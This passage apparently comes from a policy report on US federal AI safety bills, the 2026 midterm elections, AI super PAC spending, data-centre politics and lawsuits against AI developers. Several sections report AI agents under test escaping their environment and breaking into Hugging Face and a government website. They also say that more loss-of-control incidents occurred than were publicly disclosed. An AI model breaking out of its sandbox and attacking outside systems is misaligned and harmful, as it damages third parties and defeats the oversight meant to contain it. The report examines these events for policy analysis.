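In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a different kind of bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is the same threshold as in the state laws.

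A developer of such a model would have to take part in the department's evaluation programme and hand over information on request, including the model's code, training data and weights. The department would run tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile states. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. It would also have to consider options as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seemed likely.

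The state laws rely on what developers choose to test and disclose, whereas under this bill federal officials would examine the models themselves. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could deploy a model that had done badly in the tests, unless Congress later passed a law against it. Hawley called his legislation on AI's national security risks "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

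### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier safety part of their draft, then introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The comparison below draws on two summaries published by Representative Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The 72-hour figure for the reporting deadline comes from *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill.

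| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Developers with extra duties | None | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers judge whether developers follow their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks are adequate | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; continuous assessment of adequacy for very large ones |
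| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |
| Power to halt a model | None beyond court injunctions | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
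| State laws displaced | Those specifically targeting the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | Three years after enactment | No end date |

The revision persuaded some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had fought the June draft. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Representative Trahan's office, the group endorsed the new bill because preemption now covered only the catastrophic-risk subjects addressed by the federal rules, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, also welcomed the changes but asked for more in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

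For AI safety groups the exchange was less favourable. The narrower clause still targets exactly the laws they had won in California, New York and Illinois, and would now displace them permanently. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president objected to the missing end date and warned that loose drafting might also preempt laws that protect patients and consumers. The sponsors had also dropped the whistleblower section, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called the best part of the June draft. Without it, an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the new federal office.

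In other respects the bill is stronger than any state law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, whereas an Illinois auditor may have to approve a company that fully complies with a weak framework. The bill's fines would also be much larger. A developer that hid one incident for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with $3 million for a first violation in all three states combined.

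The emergency power is the closest Congress has come to writing an enforceable limit on dangerous models. If an outside verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within three days. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days and requires a written finding. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding, and the developer can challenge it in court.

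This is still some way from an international red line, which would rule out the dangerous capability whatever the benefits. The order depends on one official's judgement at the time and lapses unless the official acts again. Under the looser ordinary standard, a very large developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a useful enough model could pass despite a serious danger. ARI complains that developers, who profit from releasing the model, would make that calculation themselves, at least at first.

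### The Hugging Face incident

In the same week, Congress learned of an accident of the kind these bills address. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, when the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the act, cited an AI system's escape that week and said that such incidents should not stay behind closed doors.

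The state laws require companies to report loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so they might well have let this incident go unreported. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a reportable incident without that condition.

The bill's text was written before news of the incident came, so the incident did not produce it. Congress reacted mainly in September, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes several responses. Hawley prepared a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack, calling the test "reckless". Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, arranged a closed briefing for lawmakers, whose speakers included Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the break-in. He also planned a bill to ban superintelligence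 and pause advanced AI development.

Cruz's change of position was the most surprising. In September 2025 he had published a "light-touch" plan for AI. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) noted that the plan could override state rules. A year later he was negotiating a safety bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The break-in was one reason, but people familiar with the talks said the main one was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.

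LaCasse reports that on 9 September OpenAI publicly asked for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices urging them to act. The company also said it would support global standards even if they slowed the development of more capable models. OpenAI had good reason to ask for rules because it had a damaging incident to explain, but its request still made it harder for members of Congress to argue that regulation would ruin the industry.

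None of this became law before the November elections. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until members had passed safeguards. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick way for them to do it. The incident did bring campaigners a great deal of attention and some unlikely allies.

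### Committees and a voluntary accord

While the bills stalled, Democrats proposed new committees. In the House, Representatives Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California pressed for a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties for a Senate version (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the same request on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

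After the elections the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate Democrats, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both, asking for a plan on AI from their first day as leader. In the letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published, he proposes a select committee and support for outside evaluators. He also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human direction. Many lists of proposed international red lines include such a ban.

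Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee. He would also have existing committees step up their oversight (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, which had unusual power, including the right to send bills to both chambers. Congress abolished that committee in 1977, after years of criticism that it promoted the industry it oversaw.

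A committee can be useful even if it passes no bills, because it can demand documents that no state law makes public. But it would take over work from committees that already oversee AI, and LaCasse expects some of their Democratic members to resist. A caucus is easier to form because it has no formal powers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes one that two House Democrats and a Republican are launching to work on AI safety.

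The White House preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Trump created a system under which developers may submit new frontier models for federal review before release. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the system's standards were opaque and its application unpredictable (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and right then asked the administration to publish the details.

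At the end of September, technology companies signed an accord after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) links the accord to public pressure over AI systems that had escaped their confines. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing.

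The accord is "morally binding", which means that no court or agency can penalise a company for breaking it. Even the state transparency laws are stronger, because a large developer that ignores its own published framework can be fined. But the accord came quickly and needed no votes in Congress. Its main political effect may be to help opponents of legislation argue that companies are already dealing with the problem.

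### The case for a single national standard

One argument for preemption is that the federal government can do things states cannot. It has classified intelligence about foreign attacks and weapons, can pay for a specialist testing agency, and can halt a model nationwide. A fine from California's attorney general does not stop a company from running a dangerous system in a data centre in Texas. This is a better argument than the cost of differing state rules, which is a weak one while the three frontier laws are so alike.

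Another argument for a national standard is democratic accountability. If companies follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, legislators in Sacramento or Albany make policy for people who cannot vote them out, whereas Congress answers to the whole country. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones became law, and that Congress could use those modest laws as a blueprint for a national standard.

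Congress could, however, do all of this without stopping states from doing more. The Center for American Progress points to the Clean Air Act, under which federal standards set a minimum and states may adopt stronger protections. A federal AI law on that model could include emergency orders and national testing while letting Illinois keep its audits. It would also answer Carson's objection to the June draft. House Democrats have talked since late 2025 of making a national AI standard a first-year priority, according to Courier Newsroom. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted that they would reconsider how far states may move ahead of Washington rather than endorse broad preemption.

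A federal safety bill without preemption would remove most of what industry gets from the bargain. Companies that already comply with three state laws would take on federal duties as well, with no assurance that a fourth state would not require more. Republicans who might accept a federal law in return for uniform rules would have less reason to vote for it. Winning those votes largely depends on offering preemption, so the practical question is what safety advocates should ask for in return.

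If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, states would lose their authority over the subjects it covers that day, but the federal rules on frameworks and on licensing verifiers would not be due until 28 August. The verifiers would then have to obtain licences and hire staff, and ARI expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI therefore proposes that the government do the checking itself at first. Congress could also delay preemption until the federal rules and verifiers are in place. Companies would lose little from that delay if they are serious about wanting a federal standard.

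A permanent preemption clause could also lock in a weak federal law. The 60-vote threshold in the Senate that protects state laws from preemption would later make the federal law hard to strengthen, and states would no longer be able to fill the gap. The June draft's three-year limit partly addressed this problem, because Congress would have had to revisit the subject or let states regulate again. A bill that combined the July version's narrow scope with the June draft's time limit would be better for safety advocates than either.

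### Where the bills stand

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of the measures below. Any bills still not enacted when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Stop states from regulating AI | The Senate removed it from the budget bill on 1 July 2025 |
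| Preemption in the defense bill | Ban enforcement of state AI laws | Republican leaders dropped it in December 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Require federal testing of the most powerful models | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Combine frontier safety rules with workforce and research programmes, and preempt state laws for three years | Discussion draft; the sponsors moved its frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
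| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require audits and incident reports, allow emergency orders and preempt similar state laws | Referred to House committees on 23 July 2026, with no floor vote |
| Obernolte's standards bill | Put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing office, into law | The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Set safety rules that both parties could accept | In negotiation in September 2026; not enacted |
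| Sanders bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Planned in September 2026; not enacted |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the Energy and Commerce Committee first among the House committees considering that bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports the vote on the standards office. The office already exists, but a statute would make it harder for a later administration to close.

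### What the new majority can do

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. They will then be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas, create committees and decide which bills reach the floor, all without the president's agreement. Preemption that Democratic leaders oppose will therefore have little chance of getting into a budget or defense bill, which is the most valuable result of the election for the defensive campaign.

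AI safety will have to compete for the investigators' time. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are keeping a list of the inquiries that members have promised, with headings for AI developers, data centres, surveillance, chips and Elon Musk's companies. In late November Jeffries promised a wide-ranging investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which is only distantly related to safety questions such as whether a model can escape its test environment.

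Passing a law is harder. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats. If all 56 voted for a safety bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate and eleven to override a veto, which takes 67 votes when every senator is present. An override would also need 290 of the 435 House members. Getting four Republican senators seems feasible, given that Hawley has sponsored a safety bill and Cruz has tried to negotiate one. Getting eleven to vote against a president of their own party seems much less likely, unless another incident changes the politics again.

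The most likely federal law is therefore one that Trump would sign. Londono (2026) welcomes this in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats towards light regulation. Democrats can offer Trump their votes in return for his signature, since he has wanted a single federal standard since 2025 and cannot get one through the Senate without them. Such a deal would roughly resemble the FRONTIER Act. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that members will regulate an industry that funds their campaigns, and expects any rules to reflect what the companies want.

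Congress may not have much time to reach a deal. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised advocates to prepare for the period just after the midterms, before the presidential primaries make agreement harder. If the parties fail to agree by then, the state laws stay in force, so safety groups can refuse a bad deal without losing those laws. Trahan responds that Congress has to act before the next major incident, and that the state laws would give no one the power to shut down the model responsible.

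## The 2026 elections

Members of Congress will vote on any federal AI law, and in 2026 both the AI industry and its critics spent heavily on their elections. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November. About $50 million of it helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

Many reports gave a much larger figure, $250 million, because they included the cryptocurrency industry's $170.5 million. The combined total is a poor measure of AI spending. More than $64 million of it was crypto money spent on a single Ohio race, in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

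### The rival networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The Texas Tribune (2026) also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as a donor. The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

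Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), it also aims to punish lawmakers who push state rules. Outsiders cannot easily trace all of the network's spending. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

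Meta has concentrated on state governments. In 2025 it set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California alone, to support candidates for state office who favour AI development. AI super PACs had spent more than $20 million on state races by August 2026, most of it from Meta and Google, as Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. This spending makes sense for a company that dislikes AI regulation, since the states have passed the only binding laws on frontier AI and their legislative races are cheap compared with races for Congress.

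Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future in order to oppose it, and calls for stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, who also runs ARI, heads its nonprofit, Public First Action. The network has a super PAC for each party, and the Democratic one is Jobs and Democracy PAC. By the end of June, Public First and Leading the Future had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates, according to a CNBC story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). The two groups said they had raised more than $200 million. Chenoweth's August figure for all AI super PACs was only $107 million, so the groups' total probably includes pledges or money held by nonprofits.

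Smaller groups were also active. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against a Republican House candidate in North Carolina, as White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which works mainly on AI regulation. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported Republicans for the Senate. Its advert in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

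Groups that want regulation seem to have outspent the industry on candidates for Congress. In late October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put direct spending by pro-AI groups at just over $29 million. Subtracting that from White's $79 million leaves about $50 million for everyone else. The two tallies may classify some groups differently, and neither captures all nonprofit spending, so the gap could be smaller. But safety advocates had enough money to compete, largely thanks to one AI company.

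### Anthropic's role

Anthropic has to comply with all three state frontier AI laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave Public First's nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The company's donation therefore can't fund campaign adverts, but it may still help the electoral side indirectly, because the nonprofit can use it for policy work and ask other donors to pay for elections.

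Critics accused Anthropic of self-interest well before the midterms. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said it was pursuing regulatory capture, meaning rules that would suit it and burden its competitors. Some journalists treat both networks' spending as industry money. White describes Public First's side as a "self-described" AI safety faction within it, and a June news story reposted by ArcaMax presents the contest as Anthropic against OpenAI.

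Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. That is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. Anthropic's defenders can add that the rules would also apply to Anthropic, and that without the company's money Leading the Future would have faced little organised opposition.

A more serious concern is that Public First might not ask for policies that Anthropic, its main donor, opposes. Anthropic backed SB 53's disclosure rules more readily than the stronger powers in SB 1047. The network can campaign for disclosure and audits without upsetting Anthropic, but it would find it much harder to campaign for a limit that stopped the company from training its next model, as some proposed red lines would.

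### New York's 12th district

The year's most expensive election contest over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember and former Palantir employee who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in Congress. Leading the Future made him its main target. Think Big called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated", and Lonsdale dismissed him as a "random legislator" who wanted to "harass and slow us down", according to Common Dreams.

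According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. By either count, this primary accounted for about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future's network had spent $8.1 million and beaten the candidate it most wanted to beat, and legislators elsewhere could conclude that supporting AI regulation might bring similar spending against them. But the winner, Lasher, was hardly an ally. Like the candidate he defeated, he supported the RAISE Act. He had co-sponsored it, according to an Axios story republished by the advocacy group Encode AI, and had also campaigned on AI safety.

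In an interview with The Intercept, Bores argued that all the money had raised AI's profile as a political issue. He had reason to say so after losing, but others drew similar conclusions. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that the primaries had not come close to silencing candidates who wanted safety regulation. Sledge suggests that the race may have pushed the industry to step back from public view, and the industry's later spending fits that account.

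Fortune (2026) argued that nobody had won. It quoted Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed SB 53, as doubting that AI was a top priority for voters. He also said the race was unusual because AI super PACs mostly back incumbents, who usually win anyway.

Fortune's interpretation of the role of money is the most convincing. Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and still lost. It is also unclear whether the attacks caused Bores to lose, because Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had his endorsement, which would have helped in any year.

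The deterrent effect of the attacks is harder to judge. Transformer's spending tracker shows that Think Big was already spending money to oppose Bores in March. Two months later the Illinois House passed its frontier AI law unopposed, so the attacks had not deterred legislators there. They may have discouraged other legislators, but a decision not to introduce a bill leaves no record.

### The November results

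Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. One was in Kansas, where Democrats had last won a Senate race in 1932.

Leading the Future played a small part in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network could have afforded more. It had $31 million available in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and it finished with just over $20 million. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

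The industry's largest loss was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Other counts range from $4.1 million to $4.5 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, ran adverts about "Data Center Darline" and won. Alliance for a Better Future supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

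Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its one clear success in a competitive race was in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Larsen's group had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary. Public First also backed Republicans, including Rhett Marques in Alabama's 2nd district. It spent $960,000 to help him win the nomination, but he lost to the Democratic incumbent. Stan cites a tally of the closest races showing that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI.

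### Win rates in safe and competitive races

Super PACs like to publicise the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates these races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races, or 56 per cent. A group can raise its overall rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win.

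The same calculation is possible for the AI groups. White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. The table below covers the competitive seats with a declared winner on the morning of 4 November, when four others were undecided. It uses White's spending figures and includes primary spending on candidates who reached the general election.

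| Group | Won | Lost | Competitive record | Share of money on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | None | South Carolina Senate ($4.1 million); North Carolina 1st ($509,000, in the primary) | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Public First | Colorado 8th ($600,000); Nebraska Senate ($263,000, in the primary) | Alabama 2nd ($960,000, in the primary) | 2 of 3 | 47% |
| Guardrails Alliance | North Carolina 1st ($612,000) | None | 1 of 1 | 100% |
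| Alliance for a Better Future | None | Senate races in Michigan ($1 million), Maine ($810,000), Iowa ($171,000) and Kansas ($81,000) | 0 of 4 | 0% |

If Leading the Future and Public First had each also supported 28 candidates in safe seats, and all of them had won, Leading the Future could report 28 wins in 30 races (93 per cent) and Public First 30 in 31 (97 per cent). The two networks would look almost equally successful, although Leading the Future had lost both of its competitive races and Public First had won two of its three.

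The competitive records are also fragile because they rest on so few races. Adding the New York primary gives Leading the Future a win and Public First a loss. Each network could then cite a fair-sounding statistic to claim it did better, because Public First would lead by races won (two in four, against one in three) and Leading the Future would lead by money. About 64 per cent of Leading the Future's competitive spending would be on the winning side. The figure for Public First would be 5 per cent, because $15 million of its money went to Bores.

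### Why a win does not show what caused it

Even a good record in competitive races would not prove that the money worked. According to Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Democrats had a very strong year, and the national result was slightly more than four points better for them than public information had suggested. Yglesias makes the point about candidates the newsletter had recommended to its readers, and most of those candidates won. A group that opposed a Republican in a close race was likely to be on the winning side regardless of its adverts.

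The national swing can make a failure look like a success. Suppose a Republican won a district by four points in 2024, and the country then moved eight points towards the Democrats. A Democrat would be expected to win that district by four points in 2026. If the Democrat won by only two, a super PAC that had attacked the Republican could claim a victory, even though its side had done worse than expected.

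Evidence about the issue has the same problem. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". This means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won in similar districts. If that share was also about 13 in 15, being a booster made no difference. Newsweek also found that support for data centres largely followed party, and Republicans had a bad year in 2026 for many other reasons.

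A better test would compare districts where AI groups advertised with similar districts where they did not, and measure how far each candidate ran ahead of or behind the national swing. Even that comparison could be biased, because the groups tend to support strong candidates. A super PAC could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which areas received its adverts, then surveying voters in all the areas or comparing precinct results. It could also show some voters adverts about AI and others adverts about health care, to separate the effect of the issue from the effect of the money.

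For AI policy, what elected officials do after the elections matters as much as who wins. Campaign spending could change votes in Congress without changing any election result, if members feared being targeted next. The best evidence of this would be that legislators changed position on an AI bill after a super PAC attacked someone like them, while those who faced no such threat did not.

### Opposition to data centres

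Voters heard more about the building of data centres than about any other AI issue. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television adverts mentioning them. That is nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on all federal races. Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, usually linking data centres to electricity bills and the cost of living.

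Several analysts credited the data centre issue with deciding races. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. In Texas, Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat since 1986 to be elected the state's agriculture commissioner, and said that a pledge to fight data centres had been critical because ranchers feared for their water. These claims may be right, but Democrats were winning unexpectedly all over the country, which makes it hard to attribute particular wins to data centres. The Associated Press noted that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters.

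Local ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding on the issue itself, not between parties. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. The places that held these votes probably had stronger opposition than most, since someone had to organise to get each measure on the ballot. Even so, such a lopsided result is hard to explain unless the opposition crossed party lines.

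The issue also led candidates to change their positions before the election. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the race for governor of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium on data centres. Under pressure from a Republican opponent, he came out in favour of one and promised to end the state's sales tax exemption for developers. The research project Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winners in the races for governor that had been called supported stronger regulation or restrictions. Twelve of them supported bans or moratoriums.

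AI safety advocates can take some encouragement from this, because it shows that campaigners can turn a complaint about AI companies into an electoral problem for politicians, and the companies now have opponents in both parties. But the complaint is mostly about electricity, water and tax breaks. Refusing a data centre does not make a developer test its models, and the developer can build elsewhere. Companies can also answer these critics without changing anything about AI safety. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds data centres and asked policymakers for clear rules on how the industry builds.

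A national moratorium on data centre construction would limit the computing power available to train new models, which some safety advocates would welcome. Most of the winning governors instead wanted rules on where data centres go and who pays for their power. Those rules would let frontier development continue.

### What the adverts said

The AI networks' adverts seldom mentioned AI. The story that ArcaMax reposted describes their text as so generic that a machine might have written it. The AI and crypto industries spent millions on the Illinois primaries and often lost, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune (2026) carried in March. Their adverts and fliers only occasionally referred to either technology.

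Advertising on issues other than AI makes sense as a tactic. A super PAC can win voters over to its candidate with an advert about jobs or immigration, and only the candidate needs to know who paid for it. Safety groups have the same incentive, and the name Jobs and Democracy PAC gives no hint of the group's purpose. The drawback is that winners have no obligation to voters on AI, because voters never heard that AI was at stake.

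Candidates themselves talked about the technology industry much more openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), a study by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, searched television captions and online advert libraries from July to the end of October. It found adverts on "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor, compared with two adverts mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Most connected technology companies with high prices or corruption in Washington. Others promised to protect children online, called for pauses on data centres or linked AI to denials of health coverage. Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would have paid for these adverts only if their polling had shown that the message worked. The spending is good evidence that campaigns believed it worked, though they could have been wrong.

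Some of the adverts warned of AI's dangers, but it is unclear how many. Tech Oversight searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", so it would have missed an advert about losing control of AI or about AI-designed weapons unless the advert also used one of those phrases.

The themes that Tech Oversight lists do not include an international agreement, but opponents of regulation did make an international argument. Lonsdale objected to Bores on the grounds that slowing American companies would "make us lose to China". A candidate who supports purely domestic rules can answer that safety is worth the risk, or that the rules are too light to slow anyone down. Limits that China had also accepted would give a candidate a more direct answer.

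## Courts and state attorneys general

Lawsuits let AI safety advocates act under existing laws instead of waiting for the new Congress. In October and November 2026, nine state attorneys general and a coalition of nonprofits sued AI developers. Companies also went to court to overturn state AI laws and, in Anthropic's case, to fight a Pentagon penalty.

### What a court can do

A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives testify under oath. It can award damages to people the company has harmed. It can also order the company to do something or stop doing it, which is called an injunction, and fine the company if it disobeys. Legislatures rarely do these things to a particular company, and a new statute usually doesn't cover harm that happened before it took effect.

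Information that OpenAI was legally compelled to provide has already added to what the public knows about the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and subpoenaed it for information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta later alleged in court that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 might never have revealed the others, since it covers loss of control only when death or injury results. The true number could be higher, since Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

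### Standing

A court can use these powers only if someone with standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute, brings a case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff in federal court must show that the defendant's conduct has caused them a concrete injury or will imminently do so, and that a favourable ruling is likely to remedy it.

The Court applied the rule strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they feared the government was intercepting their calls. The Court held that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and the money they had spent guarding against interception did not count as an injury.

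This test is hard to meet for a future AI catastrophe because nobody can say when it would happen or which company would cause it, and each plaintiff faces the same danger as everyone else. An advocacy group can't easily rely on its own expenses either. In 2024 the Court ruled that spending money to oppose the approval of an abortion drug did not entitle medical associations to challenge that approval in court.

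Advocates have two ways around the federal standing rule. State courts set their own standing requirements, and a state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without having been personally harmed. Standing is not an obstacle for people whom an AI product has already harmed, and they brought the first important cases.

### Injury suits over chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she argued that the chatbot was a defective product.

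Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The ruling mattered to every developer because full constitutional protection would make it very hard to win damages over a chatbot's output.

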